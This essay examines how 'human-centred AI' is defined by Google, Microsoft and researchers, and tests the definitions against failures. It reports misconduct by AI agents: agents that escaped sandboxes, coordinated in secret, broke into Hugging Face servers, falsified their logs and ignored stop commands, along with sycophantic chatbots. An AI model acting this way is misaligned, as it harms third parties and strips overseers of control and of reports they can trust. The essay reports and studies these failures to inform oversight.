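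On the first part, Google does fairly well. In 2022 its human-centred technology group began working with Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, to introduce his ten-tone scale of skin colour. The industry had been using a six-tone scale with too few darker tones, which a dermatologist devised in 1975 to study how skin reacts to sunlight. Google adopted Monk's scale in its photo software, a phone and image search, where people could filter make-up results by skin tone.

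Google's reviewers also held back Imagen, a model that generates images. At first Google blocked it from drawing people, even in internal tests. Staff who tried it were disappointed, because rival models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces to check that existing software could pick out the realistic ones, and relaxed the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces. Google still didn't release Imagen to the public that year, because it tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when showing people in different jobs.

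In 2023 the reviewers weighed the danger of faked photographs against the benefit to small businesses, and agreed to lift the restriction and make realistic images of people available with filters and testing. In February 2024 Google had to stop its Gemini chatbot from generating people, after users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War got racially diverse ones. The reviewers had been right to worry about bias in 2022, but an attempt to correct it caused this new fault. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

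The second part of the test is harder to pass. Anybody could see Gemini's soldiers or try the skin-tone filter, but outsiders know about the refused credit project only because a Google executive chose to describe it, and they have only Google's account of why it didn't release Imagen. The company wrote that it carried out "hundreds" of reviews in 2022 and that most ended in approval if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. To judge how strict the reviewers were, an outsider would need to know how many products they refused and whether the teams made the changes they had promised. Rights activists told Reuters that internal committees can't be truly independent and that competition limits how much they will reveal.

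Some shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, tried to strengthen the checks on Google. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024) contains their proposal to make a board committee responsible for ensuring that management fully carried out the AI principles. The proposal failed at Alphabet's annual meeting that June.

The principles used to be much easier to check. From 2018 Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. A single contract to build a weapon would have shown that Google had broken this pledge. The pledge also seems to have affected the company's business. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit the principles and partly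 because it lacked some of the required government certifications.

In February 2025 Google dropped the list and replaced the principles with broad commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Google's *Responsible AI*, which announced the change, argues that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together to support national security. Google still promises to respect international law and human rights, and to check that benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. But Google itself judges whether it has met these standards, so an outsider would find it much harder to show that it had broken its word.

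Another change in wording is directly relevant to autonomous machines. The old principles made Google's AI "subject to appropriate human direction and control". The current ones, as principles.design's *Google AI Principles* reproduces them, call for "appropriate human oversight". Oversight is usually weaker than control, though the change may only be tidier drafting.

In the same announcement, Google said it had updated its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for severe risks from its most powerful models, to address the risk of an autonomous system "deliberately undermining human control". So Google was adding detail to its safety commitments in one document while removing it from another. The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* lists a launch review at DeepMind among Google's current procedures. Google still conducts safety reviews, but the phrase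 "human-centred" no longer reliably indicates where they happen.

Google therefore passes the first part of the test and only partly passes the second. The phrase is not empty branding there, because people working under it changed products. But outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's reviewers refuse one product in ten or none.

### What a loose phrase can buy

Supporters of such phrases can argue, on practical grounds, that a vague goal can win staff and money for specific work. An executive may be willing to fund human-centred technology but not a team whose stated purpose is to delay launches. According to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Google assembled its group from five or six smaller teams, and Croak announced in May 2021 that the company would double its AI ethics research staff. A single large group can also take on projects that none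 of the small teams could, and might produce work like the skin-tone scale. Google (2025) counts more than 300 papers on AI risk that inform its launch evaluations and other safeguards.

The defence holds as long as the funding lasts. A year after the promise, Google was "light on details" about how many people it had hired, according to the title of Tech Brew's article. A vague phrase also makes a team easy to dissolve, because the company can still call itself "human-centred" afterwards. If Microsoft had promised not to launch any image generator without its ethics team's approval, it would have had to withdraw that promise openly when it eliminated the team.

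### The overnight agent before a review panel

These companies have mainly been concerned with unfair bias, invasion of privacy and misuse, such as faked photographs. To prevent these harms, they rely on research, advice and review before launch. Google's principles ruled out four kinds of system until February 2025. IBM's definition would rule out systems beyond human control if the company applied it strictly, but its researchers accept fully autonomous machines as human-centred AI. Otherwise, a review panel may refuse a particular product, but no one can tell in advance from the phrase "human-centred AI" which product that will be.

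The overnight agent is not human-centred under a strict reading of IBM's definition, since nobody can direct or stop it while it works. IBM Research seems to use a looser reading, under which the agent qualifies because people designed it and use it.

If the agent's developer had a review panel, the panel would probably approve the product with conditions, such as a spending cap and a warning to keep backups. But it would review the agent before any customer had installed it. The customer decides later whether to turn on the cap and what the agent may delete, and an online shop is unlikely to have its own ethics panel.

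## Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft also uses human-centred language for AI it hasn't built yet. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the Microsoft AI division, announced a team to develop "humanist superintelligence". By this he means superintelligence that always works for people and stays under their control.

Microsoft had only recently become free to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all tasks. Its earlier deal with OpenAI had barred it from doing so, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

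### Narrow systems

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with "real restrictions on autonomy" and people always in charge. He promises a "non-negotiable human-centrism" that takes priority over faster innovation. His examples are medicine, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone who wants one.

Suleyman's case for safety relies heavily on keeping each system to one domain. AlphaGo, from the laboratory he co-founded, shows why this might work. It could only play Go, so nobody had to worry about it taking over a power station. He expects a set of narrow systems to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a single unlimited one.

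His medical example is less reassuring. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved about 85 per cent of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors working without colleagues, textbooks or web searches solved about 20 per cent. But MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", software that directs a general-purpose language model to ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. It got its best score using OpenAI's o3, a model that could also write software or plan a holiday. The system was narrow only because Microsoft set it up that way, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go.

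Suleyman wants the companion to help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported. Those aims cover most of a person's day, so it is hard to call the companion narrow.

### A promise to stop

Suleyman went further in December 2025, pledging that Microsoft would not continue developing a system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). In the interview text published by Bloomberg (2025), the pledge applies until Microsoft can "prove that it will remain safe". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports that he also called containment and alignment "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools.

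A promise not to release a system is weaker than a promise not to develop it, because the system can do damage during testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Suleyman admits that the proof he asks for doesn't exist. He uses containment to mean securing and controlling a system, and alignment to mean making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how anyone could guarantee either. Every company and government that had a system that keeps improving itself would also have to keep it contained and aligned forever.

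If Microsoft may continue only with proof, and nobody has it, Microsoft must stop as soon as one of its systems could run away. So the pledge depends on who decides that a system has reached that point, and how. Suleyman asks "who makes that assessment?" in the essay but doesn't answer.

In the same essay, he writes that humanist superintelligence would always serve people's interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". It is hard to see how Microsoft could guarantee this. While alignment remains unsolved, a company can hope its AI will serve people, or keep the AI too limited to do much harm, but it can't promise how a system far more capable than its makers will behave.

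Microsoft did have a more formal procedure in its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025. Under the framework, the company checks whether its most capable models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or operate with advanced autonomy. It rates the risk from low to critical and promises to pause development if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. These ratings give the pledge some thresholds, although Microsoft assigns them itself. The framework also makes the pledge less original than Suleyman suggested when he called it "kind of a novel position in the industry". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had also promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind.

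### What an outsider could check

Suleyman's promises differ a great deal in how far anyone outside Microsoft could test them:

| Promise | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|
| Build systems for particular domains | See which models Microsoft releases and what it sells them for |
| Restrict autonomy | Find out what a product can do without approval, once Microsoft has stated the restriction |
| Support human roles rather than take them away | Count jobs at firms that adopt the AI, though other causes would be hard to exclude |
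| Halt a system that could run away | Very little without access to unreleased models and test results |
| Keep AI "always on humanity's side" | Nothing, until somebody defines what that side is |

The promise to halt is the most important and nearly the hardest to check. If Microsoft never announces a halt, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it never built a dangerous system or built one and failed to recognise it.

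Independent testing would help, and Suleyman supports it in principle. He called for independent audits in the Bloomberg interview, according to Particle.news' *Mustafa Suleyman Sets 'Humanist Superintelligence' Red Lines*. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that in September 2026 he said companies should disclose how capable their models are to "responsible third parties". But he saw several obstacles to placing evaluators inside companies, including the difficulty of finding a neutral party, and he declined to say whether Microsoft would join an expected safety pact between laboratories.

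### The record in 2026

Microsoft's models so far don't much resemble the narrow systems in the essay. The menu on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page lists models for transcription, speech, images and code, and MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that the company advertises for "the complex problems that matter most". The first four have limited uses, but none specialises in medicine or energy. According to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), the company intends to build its own frontier models and tune them for specific industries. That is closer to MAI-DxO than to AlphaGo, because Microsoft would start with broad ability and narrow it afterwards.

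The team's leader has also changed. Suleyman wrote in November 2025 that he would lead it, with Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. By August 2026 its leader was Ali Farhadi, who had run the Allen Institute for AI, though Suleyman remained head of Microsoft AI and still led model development. The recruitment notice in Suleyman's *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025) promised "the safest, most capable systems" but listed no safety jobs among its five hiring areas, although one of them, post-training, can include work on a model's safety.

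However, he no longer ran Copilot, the Microsoft AI assistant in which many customers use those models. Bloomberg had described him as the company's consumer AI chief in December 2025, but by October 2026 Charles Lamanna and Jacob Andreou were running Copilot, according to *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026). Keeping his promises about people staying in control therefore depends partly on other executives.

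On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for public consultation. It runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, and is much more precise than the essay. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, picks out several rules about control:

- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown.
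- It must not hide a record of its actions from human auditors.
- Work done alone must have an agreed stopping condition, and the model needs fresh authorisation to go past it.
- A model with access to a computer system should have as few permissions as the job allows, and must make lasting changes visible before it carries them out.
- Text that the model finds in a file or on a web page has no authority to give it orders.

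A model must also fail at its task if succeeding would seriously break the code of conduct. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) describes this as a response to the concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to finish a job. A small-scale example is an agent that deletes tests to clear a list of errors.

Outsiders could test several of these rules, for example by giving a model a long task, ordering it to stop halfway and counting how often it carried on. But *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet using the code to train its models. The company planned to publish a revised version near the end of 2026 and apply it from 2027. Microsoft calls the draft a "north star" rather than a guarantee of how its models behave now, so a model that resisted shutdown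 in 2026 would not show that the company had broken a promise.

The code also covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not models from other companies that Microsoft uses or hosts. That leaves out much of Copilot, which sends some tasks to OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026).

### How closely people supervise Microsoft's agents

The amount of supervision depends on the product and its settings. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, launched a coding agent in May 2025 that works in the background on faults a programmer assigns to it. The agent works on a separate copy of the code and submits its repair as a draft for a person to review. This is close to the arrangement that would turn the overnight agent into a supertool. But in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, programmers can turn on a setting that approves an agent's actions automatically.

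Microsoft's leaders expect agents to do more on their own. A month after promising restrictions on autonomy, Suleyman predicted that autonomous assistants would be reliably useful within six to 18 months and could handle the next year's holiday shopping. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants people to treat agents like employees, according to Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*. Employees have managers and limited permissions, so treating agents this way could place them under more control than many are now. It could also encourage people to see agents as colleagues, a metaphor Shneiderman warns against.

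Suleyman has wavered about what this means for employees. In the essay he promised AI that would "support and grow human roles", then forecast that it would take over white-collar work within 18 months. Okemwa reports that in June 2026 he softened the forecast, saying that AI would automate mundane tasks.

### A start-up with a similar message

The start-up humans& also describes itself as "human-centric" and wants AI to help people work together, but it says much less about danger. Its founders include former researchers from Anthropic and xAI and an early Google employee. In January 2026 The New York Times and TechCrunch reported that it had raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion. One founder, Andi Peng, told The New York Times that Anthropic liked to highlight how many hours its models could work alone, and that this had never been Peng's own motivation. Peng's disagreement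 with the makers of autonomous agents is about what is worth building, and it doesn't limit what a model may do. The company's launch statement also listed "long-horizon" reinforcement learning among its research interests. This method trains models on tasks with many steps, which can also make agents better at working alone for long periods.

### Positioning, or something to be held to

There is a good case that Microsoft uses "humanist" partly to stand out from rivals. Suleyman rejected a race to AGI just as Microsoft became free to compete, with a team that included researchers hired from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2025), he also insisted that the company would still innovate quickly. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026, within days of publishing the code, he argued that Anthropic's way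 of training Claude could make AI impossible to control. He objects to treating AI as though it might be conscious. Microsoft's Copilot still sends some of its customers' work to Anthropic's models.

That is awkward for Microsoft but not quite a contradiction, since Suleyman could believe that today's Claude is safe enough to sell and that the danger lies in what the training will lead to. Reuters reports that Microsoft had been working on the code for five to six months, so it was not a hasty response to Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed slowing AI development that week. A company can also keep a promise that benefits it commercially.

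The best reply to the charge is that other people can hold the company to a public promise. This has worked at Microsoft. In 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, and the company cut off some of the unit's services after an investigation. Journalists could make the case because the rule was specific and they found evidence of a breach.

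The code's rule against resisting shutdown could work in the same way from 2027, if the revision keeps it. The pledge to halt development probably couldn't, because the evidence would be inside Microsoft and Suleyman never said what would count as a breach. The pledge might still matter within the company, where an engineer worried about a new model could quote it to a manager.

### The overnight agent under Suleyman's rules

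Suleyman mainly worries that people will lose control of AI far more capable than they are. He hopes to prevent this by keeping systems narrow, restricting their autonomy and halting development if a system could escape control. The draft code adds rules for how the models should behave. The essay rules out an unlimited, highly autonomous superintelligence, but it is hard to name a product on sale that the essay clearly excludes.

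The overnight agent is narrow in that it only maintains an online shop. But it has few restrictions on its autonomy, and Suleyman doesn't say how many would be enough, so the firm can't tell clearly from his essay whether the agent meets his standard.

The draft code is stricter. If the agent ran on one of Microsoft's own models, it would need an agreed stopping point, such as the end of the engineer's list or eight in the morning. It would also have to be given fewer permissions, because repairing a broken link doesn't require the power to delete customer orders. Before permanently deleting anything, it would have to show that it was about to do so. This would save the orders table only if the agent then had to wait for an answer, because nobody would read a notice posted at three in the morning before the table was gone. If the firm ran the agent on Claude through Microsoft's cloud, the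 draft code wouldn't apply.

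## Four kinds of failure set against the definitions

A harmful system counts against a definition of human-centred AI only if the system met that definition. A driver's death in a car without an airbag doesn't show that airbags fail. Before drawing conclusions from a failure, it helps to check whether the definition would have ruled the system out, mentions a safeguard against the harm, or does neither.

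Most safety claims are also about likelihood, so a single failure rarely refutes them. One failure would refute the claim that an agent never exceeds a strict spending cap, but testing whether a design leads to fewer unexpected bills requires a comparison with similar agents.

### Agents that nobody was directing

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone.

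Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring software would check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn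 how the scoring worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to their search for ready-made solutions. The attack didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's software didn't check how they had got the flags.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some noted in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. One held back for that reason, then carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to join in. An agent can evidently recognise a limit and still cross it, so a safeguard that only tells agents what they may not do is unreliable.

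People had chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. The alert that exposed the agents' activity came on 19 July, eight days after the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion.

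METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, and the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the enormous transcripts. However, OpenAI's own account agrees with METR's on the basic facts.

The seven usages differ widely on a system like this:

| Usage | Would it have ruled the system out? | Safeguard it names |
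|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman's supertools | Yes, because nobody was following what the agents did | Displays, logs and interlocks |
| Xu's human-AI teaming | Yes under the 2025 wording, unclear under the 2026 wording | A person who leads and makes the final decisions |
| Stanford HAI | No | An ethics review, for its own grants only |
| CHAI | Yes, if the agents treated a high score as their whole objective | Uncertainty about what people want |
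| Google's and Microsoft's guidelines | Google's nearly would, Microsoft's would not | Ways for a user to intervene or set limits |
| Responsible-AI teams | No | Review before launch, which comes after a test like this one |
| Humanist superintelligence | Unclear, because Suleyman doesn't say how much autonomy is too much | A halt if a system could escape control |

The incident tests part of Shneiderman's programme. OpenAI had put the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. A sandbox is an interlock in Shneiderman's sense, and the agents got round it. But he also wants people to see what a machine is doing, and OpenAI was not running its monitoring software, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, on this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before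 the break-in. The incident is therefore evidence against relying on interlocks alone, but it did not test interlocks combined with monitoring.

Logs turned out to be less dependable than Shneiderman's comparison with flight recorders suggests. A pilot can't rewrite the flight recorder during a flight, but in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of what they had done. The firm with the overnight agent should therefore keep its logs where the agent can't change them.

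The agents pursued a score regardless of what anybody wanted, which is close to what CHAI's Stuart Russell warned about. This supports his account of the problem, but it is little evidence for or against his proposed solution, because OpenAI did not train these agents by solving assistance games.

The rule that fits best is in Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which requires a model to fail at its task if succeeding would seriously violate the code. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and now rewards its models for stopping safely when a task is broken. Microsoft only published its draft in September, so the rule isn't evidence that the company foresaw the problem.

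### A person who watches and misses it

Other systems fail while someone is watching. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, describes an agent that began deleting a user's emails in bulk and kept going despite repeated commands to stop. Oversight worked, because the user could see the deletions, but control failed because the commands didn't stop the agent. The catalogue also lists an agent whose code for checking who could enter an app let in the people it should have blocked. The fault went out in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed.

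People miss such faults partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard evidence against it. This bias can lead someone to act on bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Laziness is part of the explanation. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. According to the report, people may also miss the signs of an error or assume that the machine's judgement is better than theirs.

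Putting an expert in charge may not solve this. *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial plants, explains that operators of an automated plant get little practice at running it by hand, so their skills fade. They also lose track of what the plant is doing. Yet the designers leave them the emergencies, which take more skill than the routine work did. As the automation improves, emergencies become rarer and operators become less prepared for them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. An engineer who has let the overnight agent do all the repairs for a year will probably be a worse judge of repairs than when the agent started.

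How often people accept bad advice depends heavily on the set-up. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

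*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a much smaller effect in an experiment that compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice that could contradict it, and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. In both samples, people were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

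These participants had already committed to an answer, which may have made them harder to sway than an engineer who opens a finished repair with no answer of their own. The experiment also measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they noticed what the AI had missed.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied work closer to the engineer's job. In it, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily spotted the defects that the checks exposed. They often missed the others while feeling highly confident, and some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the fault. So a firm can't tell whether its engineer is overseeing the agent well by asking the engineer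 or by counting clicks.

### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend Bainbridge's argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They note that nobody can test an agent in advance for everything it might do, so somebody has to judge its actions while it works. That takes attention, skill and an understanding of what the agent is doing. Long use of automation weakens all three, so working with an agent gradually makes the person overseeing it less able to catch its mistakes.

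They add that training could make this worse, because developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. A tired user approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so a model trained on those approvals may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

Their remedies include having overseers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, do some of the work without AI to keep their skills, and take turns so that nobody watches for too long. The person who approves a result shouldn't be someone who benefits from approving it. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

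Evidence from working programmers is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved, from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Reviewers might have grown careless, or the code might have improved. Planting errors in the code would help distinguish the two explanations, because the tester would know how many there were to find.

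*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. A command can delete a database table and leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without looking closely more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more heavily. Either way, telling overseers about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make them check actions carefully.

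Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. This answers the comparison well but doesn't show that people can't adapt. They also reject the hope that alignment will soon make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has shown that it will.

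Their slogan goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Much of the research they cite is about people who use AI to write or make decisions, and someone who spends all day looking for an agent's mistakes might get better at finding them. AI also doesn't always sway professionals. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had an AI's assessment and those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't simply copying the AI, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught an error. The narrower claim that an overseer's presence proves very little seems secure.

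None of the seven usages excludes a system because its overseer has stopped paying attention. Xu comes closest to a direct safeguard, with a car that tracks whether the driver's eyes are on the road, but Dissanayake's participants were looking at the code and still missed the fault. Shneiderman's interlocks and undo commands protect better against this failure because they work whether or not anybody is alert. Microsoft's guideline to tell users how often a product fails would help if the product gave a figure. The off-switch game allows for human error, but a machine that expects enough error has a reason to defer less.

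The other usages mostly don't address over-reliance. Stanford's ethics panel might ask about it in a particular project, but the institute's principles don't mention it. Microsoft's draft code would require an agent to show a person any lasting change before making it, which helps only if the person understands what they see.

### A satisfied user who ends up worse off

In the next kind of failure, the machine does what the user likes. An experiment on flattery came up in Shneiderman's correspondence about "just a tool". Cheng, Lee and colleagues published it in *Science* in March 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

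They first measured how much chatbots flatter. Across 11 leading models, the AI endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster the opposite in 51 per cent of these cases.

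Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to flatter or not. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

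| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like tone | 62 per cent higher (2.07 points) | 28 per cent lower (1.34 points) |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 43 per cent higher (1.55 points) | 21 per cent lower (1.04 points) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25 per cent higher (1.03 points) | 10 per cent lower (0.49 points) |

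The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, but it came from a single conversation of eight exchanges, and many people consult a chatbot every day. The researchers measured what people intended to do, so nobody knows how many actually failed to apologise to a friend. In all three experiments, participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again.

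Flattery is a problem for any definition that judges a product by its users' satisfaction. A flattering chatbot would score well on the engagement and satisfaction figures that teams using Google's guidebook relied on. Following Microsoft's guidelines on learning from users' behaviour and encouraging feedback could make it more flattering. In his essay, Suleyman promises a companion that makes people feel supported, but he gives no way to tell support from flattery.

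The user also keeps full control. Shneiderman's control panel could include a slider for praise, and some people would turn it up. He worries about people who stop taking responsibility, so he recognises the harm, but his safeguards don't prevent it. Making the machine seem less human probably wouldn't help either. In the first experiment, a neutral, machine-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise.

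Three usages do include a relevant safeguard. In CHAI's assistance game, a machine gains nothing by flattering someone into approval. This protects someone who would rather hear the truth, but helps much less if the person prefers praise. Google PAIR's exercise of imagining a perfectly optimised reward would expose the problem with aiming for high ratings. Landay's method would count the other person in the quarrel, who has the most to lose, as part of the community.

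None of the seven usages, as its main supporters state it, rules out a chatbot because it flatters people. Guest would rule out a flattering companion chatbot, but only by classing all companion chatbots as harmful. Xu's account of teaming does not address flattery, even though a teammate who always agrees is not much use. Responsible-AI teams can study flattery, but the term "responsible AI" does not require a company to act on what they find.

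### Full control in the wrong hands

Sometimes the AI system does what the user tells it to do, and the user intends the harm. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns about criminals and other attackers who use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen this rise in several sectors of the economy since September.

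The attackers' agents exploit familiar kinds of weakness, but they search faster and more thoroughly than people do and cost little to run at scale. They can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The activity is "noisy", so defenders can detect it fairly easily for now, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

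Much of the software was built for security testers, who attack a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. A tester and a thief can run the same program with the same displays, logs and stop button, so both have high automation and high human control. They differ in whether the system's owner agreed to the attack, which no measure of control could show.

None of the usages rules out such an agent by design. A thief can lead a human-AI team and keep "ultimate authority" over it, or follow all 18 of Microsoft's guidelines. Suleyman wants AI to stay on humanity's side, but that aim doesn't settle what it should do when one person attacks another. Russell's first principle does better in theory, because "human preferences" include the victim's. But the basic assistance game has only one person, and how a machine should weigh many people's wishes is still an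 open problem.

Company review panels and Stanford's ethics review treat misuse as a harm and try to prevent it. They can refuse a customer, delay a product or demand changes to a project. Under its governance framework, Microsoft also checks whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks. But each of these checks covers only one institution's own work, and the NCSC found attackers using cheap open models, which anyone can download, and access bought from illegal resellers.

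Leaving misuse out of a definition of human-centred AI isn't necessarily a fault, but it is one when the definition includes a general claim of safety. An airbag isn't faulty because it doesn't prevent car theft, since its maker never claimed it would. Shneiderman's supertools, however, are supposed to be "reliable, safe, and trustworthy", so a buyer could reasonably ask who they are meant to be safe for.

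### "It was never human-centred"

After a failure, a supporter of human-centred AI can reply, often fairly, that the system was never human-centred. Shneiderman published his conditions years before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's account shows that the agents didn't meet them. He could fairly say that the incident counts against a different approach from his.

OpenAI makes the related point that the safeguards it gives customers were not in place during the test. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI doesn't use this to excuse itself, and writes that the incident "should never have occurred". Hugging Face suffered the attack whether or not the agents were a product. A break-in by agents with those safeguards in place would count against OpenAI's point.

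The reply is unfair when the failure is the only reason for saying that the system didn't qualify. Suppose the vendor of the overnight agent advertises it as human-centred, the agent deletes the orders table, and the vendor then says that a truly human-centred agent would have asked first. If the advertisement promised that the agent would ask, the customer can prove that the vendor broke a promise. If it didn't, the vendor has changed the definition after the event. The philosopher Antony Flew called this the "no true Scotsman" move, after a man who insists that no Scotsman would do some dreadful thing and, when one does, says that the offender is no true Scotsman. If every agent that does harm is excluded in this way, no evidence could refute the claim that human-centred agents do no harm, and the claim doesn't help a buyer choose an agent.

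Vague words make the same escape easier. OpenAI writes that AI systems should always remain under "meaningful human control", but after any accident, somebody can say that the control wasn't meaningful. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues describe would make such a phrase more specific. The firm could decide in January that its oversight is meaningful only if the engineer catches nine out of ten planted faults. If the engineer manages that all year and the shop still loses as much data as similar shops with no overseer, that would be evidence against the claim that this oversight prevents losses.

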